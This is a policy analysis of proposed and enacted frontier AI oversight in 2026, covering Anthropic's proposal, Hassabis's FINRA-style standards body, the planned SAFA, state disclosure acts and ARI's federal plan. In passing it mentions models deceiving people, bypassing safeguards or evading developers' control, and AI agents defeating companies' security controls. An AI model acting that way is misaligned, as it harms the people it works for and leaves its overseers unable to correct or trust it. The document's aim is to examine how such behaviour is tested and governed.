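Critics have accused Anthropic of designing rules that would protect its own position. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power* (2026), suspected "a market leader that wants to freeze the market", though he said this was hard to prove. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork.

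Amodei responds that small companies would be exempt. He wrote in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Anthropic has also supported the exemption in California's SB 53 for companies with revenue below $500 million, and had proposed an early version of it, according to Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*.

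This addresses Miller's example, since a ten-person start-up would almost certainly fall below the financial thresholds, but it is less convincing for large developers of open-weight models. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models, but the framework has no separate provision for them. An evaluator asked whether a model is safe "even taking active safeguards into account" would have to consider that anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A covered company that publishes its models' weights would find it harder to pass than Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its Claude models.

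Even a fair exemption does not settle who should write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

Other critics fear the government more than the company. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, compared the proposed agency to the American offices that issue driving licences, which are notorious for their queues. He expects models to wait for approval while China carries on without the same constraints, and he considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Kahn replies that restaurants and car makers compete despite safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Sacks's objection to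 queues applies better to Amodei's essay than to the framework, which does not make developers wait for a certificate before each launch.

Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, providing a real case against which to judge the fear of state power. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, published by the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) objects that nobody could have known the rule in advance, that the legal basis was doubtful, and that the government had not treated similar models from other companies the same way. He still sees a role for the government, which he wants Congress to set out in law.

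Anthropic likewise said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the June action was not such a process. Amodei had already written that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with AI on their own. On the company side, he points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. However, the trust can restrain only Anthropic, and a rival without a similar body would answer only to its shareholders unless a law required otherwise.

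## Google DeepMind's proposal and the industry's own standards authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a private standards body that the industry would pay for and the federal government would oversee. Developers would eventually have to pass its tests before selling a frontier model in the United States. OpenAI would leave the final decision on a release to the developer, while Anthropic's chief executive would let a government agency overrule the developer. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body without the government oversight Hassabis had proposed.

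### What Hassabis proposes

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argues that AI is advancing faster than researchers' understanding of it, and that commercial and geopolitical rivalry leaves too little time to catch up. The standards body he proposes would write tests for frontier models and, where national security was at stake, run them with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk abilities. Some would check whether a model acting on its own tries to deceive people or bypass its safeguards.

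Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need leading researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* adds that Hassabis wants most board members to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

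A model would count as frontier-class if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the parameters. This definition could cover both Larkspur and Kestrel, the hypothetical developers that fall outside Anthropic's criteria.

However, the body would update the thresholds as AI improves, which could let dangerous models escape review. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 in January and rises to 90 in July. An open-weight model that scores 85 would need a review in March but not in August, although it would be just as able to help someone grow a virus. A fixed threshold for each dangerous ability would avoid this, but the body would have more models to review every year as more developers reached it.

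The tests would change perhaps every quarter at first, as the body replaced benchmarks that had become too easy. Developers would help write the early tests, and the body would later build its own secret ones. Hassabis does not propose retesting released models whenever the tests change. He expects developers to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities that emerge after release, but a model could otherwise stay on sale for a year after passing only tests that the body had since replaced several times.

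### From voluntary review to a condition of sale

At first, developers could voluntarily share a model for up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Trump's executive order. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

Hassabis gives no date for this second stage and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests had been shown to work. If developers had a say, they would have a reason to argue that the tests were not ready. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the non-profit LawZero, understood the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Congress could provide one by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless a public supervisor found them unreliable.

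Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the dangers became serious enough. Rival companies that agree to hold back their products usually risk breaking antitrust law, so Thomas (2026) proposes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress write an exception for safety coordination. Thomas had suggested a similar body in April, three months before Hassabis, and his article for Lawfare gives much of the institutional detail that Hassabis leaves out.

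### How FINRA works

Hassabis's proposal is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerages. FINRA took its present form in 2007 and has more than 3,000 member firms. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Members fund FINRA through fees, which depend partly on their revenue and staff.

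FINRA writes rules for its members, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC can also add to or delete from FINRA's rules. FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and question their staff. If the examiners find a serious breach, the firm can settle the charge or contest it before a hearing panel. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

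FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Because membership is compulsory, an expelled brokerage generally has to stop dealing with the public.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerages | No membership rule; participation voluntary at first |
| Funding | Mainly fees from members | Mostly industry, by a method he leaves open |
| Examinations | Regular inspections of firms | Tests of models; good company practices only encouraged |
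| Fines | Yes | None proposed |
| Expulsion | Yes | None proposed; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
| Public supervisor | SEC approves rules, hears appeals and inspects FINRA | "Federally overseen", by an agency he does not name |

The new body would eventually have more power than FINRA in one respect, because FINRA does not test every share before a broker may sell it. FINRA mainly supervises firms, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators supervise AI developers, whereas Hassabis's body would mainly test products. Hassabis would encourage developers to vet key staff, secure their networks and fund safety research, but a developer's model could still pass if the developer ignored this advice.

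### FINRA's record

Critics have long accused FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly made this complaint, and that whistleblowers say FINRA does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

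FINRA's largest penalty supports part of Bennett's argument. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The fine was about 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, but it would have been less than 0.06% for a bank with $100 billion in revenue. A frontier developer that expected to earn $20 million a day from a new model would recover a $57 million fine in three days.

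FINRA also seems to have been slow to use its powers. It gained the authority to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but applied the label to no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting examined public records of customer complaints, regulatory cases and links to brokers from expelled firms, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. The discrepancy needs some explanation, although SLCG may be inclined to see misconduct because it advises lawyers who handle securities cases, and FINRA may have had information that the public records lacked.

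The most serious failure involved Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud worth about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, before FINRA took its present form. The staff failed to pursue the case fully, partly because they were unsure whether the certificates of deposit Stanford sold from Antigua counted as securities. The SEC, which was supposed to catch what FINRA missed, had also suspected Stanford for years. An AI standards body could face a similar dispute over whether its rules covered a model that a developer used only internally.

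This suggests that an industry body with compulsory membership, legal powers and a federal supervisor can still be lenient, and the body Hassabis proposes would start with less authority. It does not show that a government agency would have done better with the same brokerages.

### Five unresolved questions

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published one of the fullest critiques nine days after Hassabis's essay. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider a FINRA-style body a reasonable idea but think its success will depend on details nobody has settled. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They raise five questions:

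1. Can the body be independent of the companies that fund it?
2. How will it protect dangerous findings? FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI tester soon would, and its early access to every leading model would make it a prime target for spies.
3. Will anyone else trust it? Allied governments may resist an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. The public may distrust tests that ignore jobs, privacy and inequality.
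4. Will it have access and staff? Companies currently grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and employ a growing share of the people able to do the work.
5. Can it measure what matters? Test scores carry uncertainty that evaluators often do not report, and a model can change after its test.

They answer the fifth question by proposing to certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single score, and to state openly that early results are provisional. This is more honest than a simple pass or fail, but it is hard to combine with Hassabis's second stage, in which the body must decide whether a particular model may go on sale.

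The proposal has three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. Setting these boundaries in advance would leave officials less room to classify everything after an alarming result, which would help prevent the secrecy that critics dislike in the NSA's scheme.

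### Who pays the examiner

Nguyen and colleagues explain the danger of industry funding by comparing it with how credit-rating agencies are paid. A bank that creates a bond pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire another. The agencies gave their top grade, triple-A, to large numbers of securities built from risky mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

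The comparison with rating agencies only partly fits a single compulsory standards body. Rating agencies competed for each bank's business, but a developer could not take its model to a more lenient standards body. The industry could still press for a small budget or easy tests. If participation were voluntary, a large developer could also threaten to leave and withdraw its funding.

Nguyen and colleagues would reduce this influence by separating three jobs and their funding from the start. Only funders outside the industry would pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. RAND, for example, could contribute experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could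 contribute expertise in civil rights.

Companies would also sign multi-year agreements that tied their funding to access, including access to internal models, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would deal with the threat of companies leaving, at least until the agreements expired.

The plan's weak point is its neutral funding, because Nguyen and colleagues do not identify the source. The obvious candidates are government, which they want to keep from writing the tests, and philanthropy. The plan also makes nobody responsible for blocking a model that the evaluators find dangerous. Developers would find it harder to influence separate institutions than a single one, but someone would still have to turn the institutions' findings into a decision within a few weeks of a launch.

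Thomas would keep the work in one body but fund it through a charge on companies that provide computing power, who would pass it on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate to prevent anyone from underfunding the body or letting it grow without limit. He prefers this to annual funding from Congress, which he considers unstable. The charge would spread the cost well beyond the frontier developers, but Google is both a frontier developer and a large provider of computing power, so it would keep more influence than the plan suggests.

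### Keeping the board independent

Regulatory capture could mean that the members write weak rules that suit them all, or strict rules that suit the largest and keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made the second charge in September, accusing the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that everyone accepts the need for guardrails and that the dispute is over "who writes them". Cohere competes with these companies, so it also has an interest in who writes the rules.

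Hassabis would give open-source developers representatives on the board and exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. But he would let the standards body set that threshold. If established developers influenced the decision, they could choose which competitors had to bear the cost of testing. Thomas would avoid this by giving the public supervisor control of the threshold. He would start with models trained with at least 10^26 operations, then move to a measure of capability.

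He considers the board perhaps the most important part of the design. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If one public governor regularly sides with the industry, the vote is tied at 11 to 11, and if two do, the industry wins 12 to 10. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related worry, "composition drift", in which public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

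Thomas also proposes that independent members outnumber industry members by two or three. The developers would elect the industry members jointly, so no company would have a guaranteed seat once the membership was large enough. Terms would last more than four years and end at different times, and only the board could remove its members.

Each new member would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones, and the supervisor could then veto the choice. On a board like FINRA's, a candidate backed by all 12 public governors and five of the 10 industry governors would lose despite having 17 of the 22 votes. The rule would keep out unqualified political appointees, but it would also let half of the industry governors block an independent critic.

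Thomas has two further replies to fears of capture. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one of them will usually want the body to enforce it against the others. And if the board fails to write a necessary rule by a legal deadline, the supervisor could write it instead. The first argument is weak where all the developers share an interest, such as keeping inspectors away from internal models, and the supervisor's power to step in is then the main protection.

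### Choosing a supervisor and giving it power

The administration's version of the plan would reportedly have the SEC supervise the new body. The SEC has more experience supervising such bodies than any other agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge tests of hacking or biological weapons capabilities. He would build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department, separate from NIST. Building on CAISI would be difficult because its director resigned after about three months, according to Kahn's reporting in July.

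Thomas sets out what happens when a developer breaks a rule, which few of the other proposals do. The body's enforcement staff would examine how a company chooses its data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment even if only the developer's own employees would use them. A disputed finding would usually lead to a settlement that fixed the problem. The body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of models already in use. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and a federal court.

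Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but could not vote on them. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies from offering a foreign model unless the body had certified it. The supervisor would test foreign open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. Anyone deploying one would have to confirm that they had not weakened its safeguards. He accepts that this would control businesses better than individuals, who could still download a model from abroad.

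A government agency could in principle do all of this without an industry body, and Thomas acknowledges that Congress could let one pay market salaries, collect its own fees and write rules quickly. But he estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, and says Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. Congress has repeatedly given similar freedom to industry bodies, including those for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

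Political independence is also part of his case. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, likewise prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. This argument is strongest for the board's daily decisions, because a politically controlled supervisor could still veto board members and reject the board's rules.

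The idea attracted unusually broad support. According to Kahn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and both Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who attacked Anthropic's proposed agency, thought an industry body was better than direct government regulation. Most of these people run companies that would prefer an industry body to a government regulator, so their support is weak evidence that the design would work, but it did suggest that the plan could win political approval.

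### The draft order stalls

The White House was already considering a similar regulator. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the administration was weighing an independent body that would vet models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it.

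Officials drafted an executive order but never issued it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order lacked enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

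The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a weaker agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories included both companies whose leaders had opposed the draft order. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the agreement has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* describes the agreement's standards as voluntary, so a company that breaks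 them faces no legal penalty under it.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement as a path towards self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are deciding these questions in private, without political accountability. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Hassabis's design would at least have given public officials a formal role, but the companies' next plan reportedly dropped that role.

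### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to create the new body without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李 lists its planned duties:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
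- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying auditors and auditing organisations

The incident rules could fill a gap, since developers largely decided for themselves how to disclose the July break-ins. Certification might also help exclude incompetent auditors. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors from an approved list, those auditors will have the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers they rate.

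The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to cover increasingly complex models and wanted tests beyond CAISI's. The group also had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work or how companies would become members. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, but the standards could cover their models later if those models became capable enough.

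The names under discussion suggest that the companies want political and scientific credibility. Candidates for the leading posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, Biden's former science adviser. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list. Christiano has the technical knowledge the job requires, but his board seat would probably disqualify him as an independent member under FINRA's rules.

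Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on safety standards. One person who had worked with it warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the underlying problem. SAFA would have to do something the Forum does not, such as publicly reporting a member's failure or expelling that member. Stan found that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

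By early December 2026 the companies had not publicly announced SAFA's launch, leaders or rules. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small US exchange, had taken the more formal step of filing proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The standards would require an annual independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. The SEC supervises stock exchanges, so this plan has the public oversight that SAFA lacks. But exchanges normally set such requirements only for companies listed on them, and a developer could list elsewhere.

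### The July and September plans compared

| Enforcement question | Hassabis's design, July | SAFA, September |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Yes, if it reaches the benchmark scores; includes foreign and open-weight models | SAFA would set the benchmarks; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |
| Does the evaluator get access? | If the developer agrees, for up to 30 days; later a condition of US sale | Undecided, as is SAFA's own role in testing |
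| Is the finding reliable? | Frequently updated tests, eventually secret and independent of developers | Depends largely on the auditors SAFA certifies and the standards it gives them |
| Who may act on it? | The developer at first; later, a failed model could not enter the US market | The developer, unless members agree to give SAFA more power |
| Does the penalty change conduct? | No fines, but eventually a possible loss of US sales | No penalty announced |

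If a model failed the biological-risk test during the voluntary stage, Hassabis's body could warn the developer but not stop the launch. Once passing became compulsory, the developer would have to fix the model or give up its American customers, a much larger loss than any fine FINRA has imposed. The developer might still launch the model abroad, and if it published the parameters there, Americans could download them.

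Under SAFA, the outcome would depend on what the members had agreed. They could sign contracts requiring them to delay a release after a failed test, which a court might enforce. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could also give a voluntary body some influence before Congress acts by buying only from developers that follow standards approved by CAISI. A developer with large government contracts would then have a reason to wait, but one that sold mainly to the public, or had never joined SAFA, could launch on schedule.

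## State laws and bills before Congress in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed an act that requires frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Developers must comply with these acts, whereas joining the industry's planned standards authority is optional. None of the acts lets an official stop a release. In November 2026, California's governor recommended adding that power. Congress had not yet passed a frontier AI law.

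### What the three acts require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's governor thought her state's original act was too vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law.

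AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S.8828* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* now share most of their wording. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained or started training such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

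The acts deal only with catastrophes, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by evading the control of its developer or user
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight

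The last condition appears to leave out a criminal who directs a model step by step through a break-in, however much damage it does.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework on ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. It must follow the framework and review it every year. When it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than the day of release. The main differences between the acts are these:

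| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
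| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But they define a critical incident narrowly, much as Anthropic does. A developer has to report the theft of a model's parameters only if the theft leads to death or injury. OpenAI could also have argued under these acts that it did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

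New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the scheme. A developer may not build or operate a frontier model in either state without this statement. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and neither act lets the state refuse it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

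Only Illinois requires an audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer substantially complied. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general also has a right only to the redacted version.

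Other states considered audit requirements but did not enact them. New York's legislature passed one, but it was later removed in negotiations with "heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's lawmakers dropped a planned audit requirement from SB 53, which a staff analysis for the California State Assembly calls "a very light-touch approach".

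If a model failed a biological-risk test two weeks before launch, the developer would have to publish a summary of the result on launch day. Releasing the model would break the law only if the developer's own framework forbade it, in which case the attorney general could sue for a penalty afterwards.

### What a $3 million penalty can deter

The penalties are small compared with the companies' revenue. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue and $3 million is 0.6%. OpenAI had revenue of roughly $13 billion in 2025, or $3 million about every two hours. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion, or $3 million about every four minutes. The EU's AI Act would allow a fine of up to $12 billion on a company of Alphabet's size.

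These ratios show that no single penalty could threaten a leading developer's finances. They don't show whether the penalty deters, because a company deciding whether to break a rule compares the penalty with what it would gain. A company that cared only about money would obey when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the state wins a penalty, *F* is the size of the penalty and *G* is the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a risk summary costs $200,000 to prepare. With a $1 million penalty, skipping it pays only if the chance of a penalty is below 20%. Now suppose the company's framework requires it to delay a launch by a week, and the model would earn $20 million a day. Ignoring the framework is worth $140 million, so a $1 million penalty would not deter the company even if it were certain. The attorney general could try to count several violations, but would need 140 of them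 to cancel the gain.

So the penalties may be large enough to make companies publish documents but far too small to make them keep a costly safety promise. Publicity could add some pressure. A court finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would worry customers and investors, and could help people who sued over later harm, since the acts leave other legal duties in place.

Smaller developers face even less pressure. A start-up that trains a frontier model with investors' money and earns less than $500 million must publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

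### Following a framework is different from having a good one

Illinois's auditors will check whether a company kept its promises, but their audits will reveal little about whether those promises were good enough. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each test whether a model helps untrained people grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Alder has promised to withhold any model that helps more than 50% of them succeed, while Birch has set its limit at 5%. Alder's model helps 40% succeed, Birch's helps 6%, and both companies release their models. Only Birch has broken its promise, even though Alder's model helped more of the participants succeed.

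| | Limit in the framework | Trial result | Followed its framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 50% | 40% | Yes |
| Birch | 5% | 6% | No |

The auditor would pass Alder and report Birch, even though Birch's model is much less dangerous. A developer that wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to promise less. It can also weaken a promise later, because the acts give it 30 days to publish a changed framework and its reasons for the change.

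Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, designed its August 2026 plan for a federal law to address this problem. The plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets minimum federal standards. An adequacy examiner would ask whether a 50% limit was defensible and could find Alder's framework deficient before the company released anything.

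A federal regulator would set the minimum standards and review them periodically, using developers' published practices, CAISI's technical work and independent research. The standards would cover weapons (including explosives), hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Each framework would have to explain why its tests were sufficient and set the point at which the developer must respond. New methods could replace old ones, but the regulator could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

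If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of all developers. This would spread good practice quickly, but a developer might keep quiet about an effective but expensive safeguard unless it expected the requirement to hurt its rivals more than itself.

At first the government would do both kinds of check, with one team testing models and another based at each developer to inspect its practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants both because tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and nobody responded, while inspections can reveal that a developer never ran the tests.

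Private evaluators could later take over much of the compliance work, but the government would keep the judgement of adequacy. In the final phase, the developer would choose one accredited evaluator for each risk and the government would assign another. With the five hypothetical evaluators used to illustrate Anthropic's proposal, the developer could still pick the most lenient, which has a 30% chance of reporting a problem. If the government assigned one of the other four at random (a 75% chance on average), the chance that at least one of the two would report it is

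1 − (0.7 × 0.25) = 82.5%

provided that the two work independently. ARI would also pass fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an evaluator's revenue could come from one developer, and rotate evaluators.

There is a reasonable case for starting with compliance. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules adopted too early may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting developers design their own practices but requiring them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Publishing Alder's 50% limit would at least let outside scientists object to it.

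The state acts do more to collect companies' claims than to verify them, and they give state agencies no specific power to test a model. ARI's plan would fill that gap if the regulator could hire enough experts and those experts could agree on what counts as adequate. CAISI has struggled to hire enough experts. Illinois's narrower audit does not need that agreement and could still reveal that a company had ignored its own rules.

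### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, uses it until June to write code and run experiments, and then releases it. A review tied to public release would happen in June, after the model had spent five months inside the developer's systems and might have helped build its successor. If the developer never released the model, no review would take place.

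The state acts partly have this problem, because they define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The public summary of the model's risks would therefore not be due until June. However, the developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

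In the example, the developer might send officials their first summary in March or April, and no outsider would have to test the model first. California lets the developer choose a different "reasonable" schedule, but New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. From 2028, Illinois's auditor could also check whether the developer had followed its own rules on internal use.

ARI would count internal use as deployment, so federal standards and examinations would apply from January. Developers would also file quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, and report any major change within four business days. The reports would use figures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people review.

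If AI agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software each week and staff examine 500, people review 5% of the work. If the agents speed up to 100,000 changes and staff still examine 500, the share falls to 0.5%, even though the company may not have changed any policy. The percentage wouldn't measure how carefully staff examined each change, so ARI would also ask whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge what they see.

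Covering internal models creates extra work, because developers produce many experimental versions that never leave the laboratory. Reviewing all of them as thoroughly as a commercial product would waste the time of scarce experts. The state acts offer a sensible limit. They call for developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though none defines the word.

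### California's proposals of November 2026

California may soon move far beyond disclosure. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. AI agents had defeated companies' security controls, and people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons, according to *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). The results came out on 18 November, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. State officials developed them with four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

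They are easy to confuse with measures that are already law:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety (SB 813) | Law, signed in September |
| A state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence (AB 1405) | Law, signed in September |
| Independent safety auditors stationed inside frontier developers | Bill |
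| Baseline safety standards for all AI companies, set by the state | Recommendation |
| Compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment | Recommendation |
| State power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency | Recommendation |
| State power to cap recursive self-improvement | Recommendation |

Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

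State standards would deal with the adequacy problem because Alder could no longer choose its own limit. Testing during training would cover internal models earlier than any of the three existing acts does. The two laws from September would create a supply of assessors, and the recommendations would require developers to use them.

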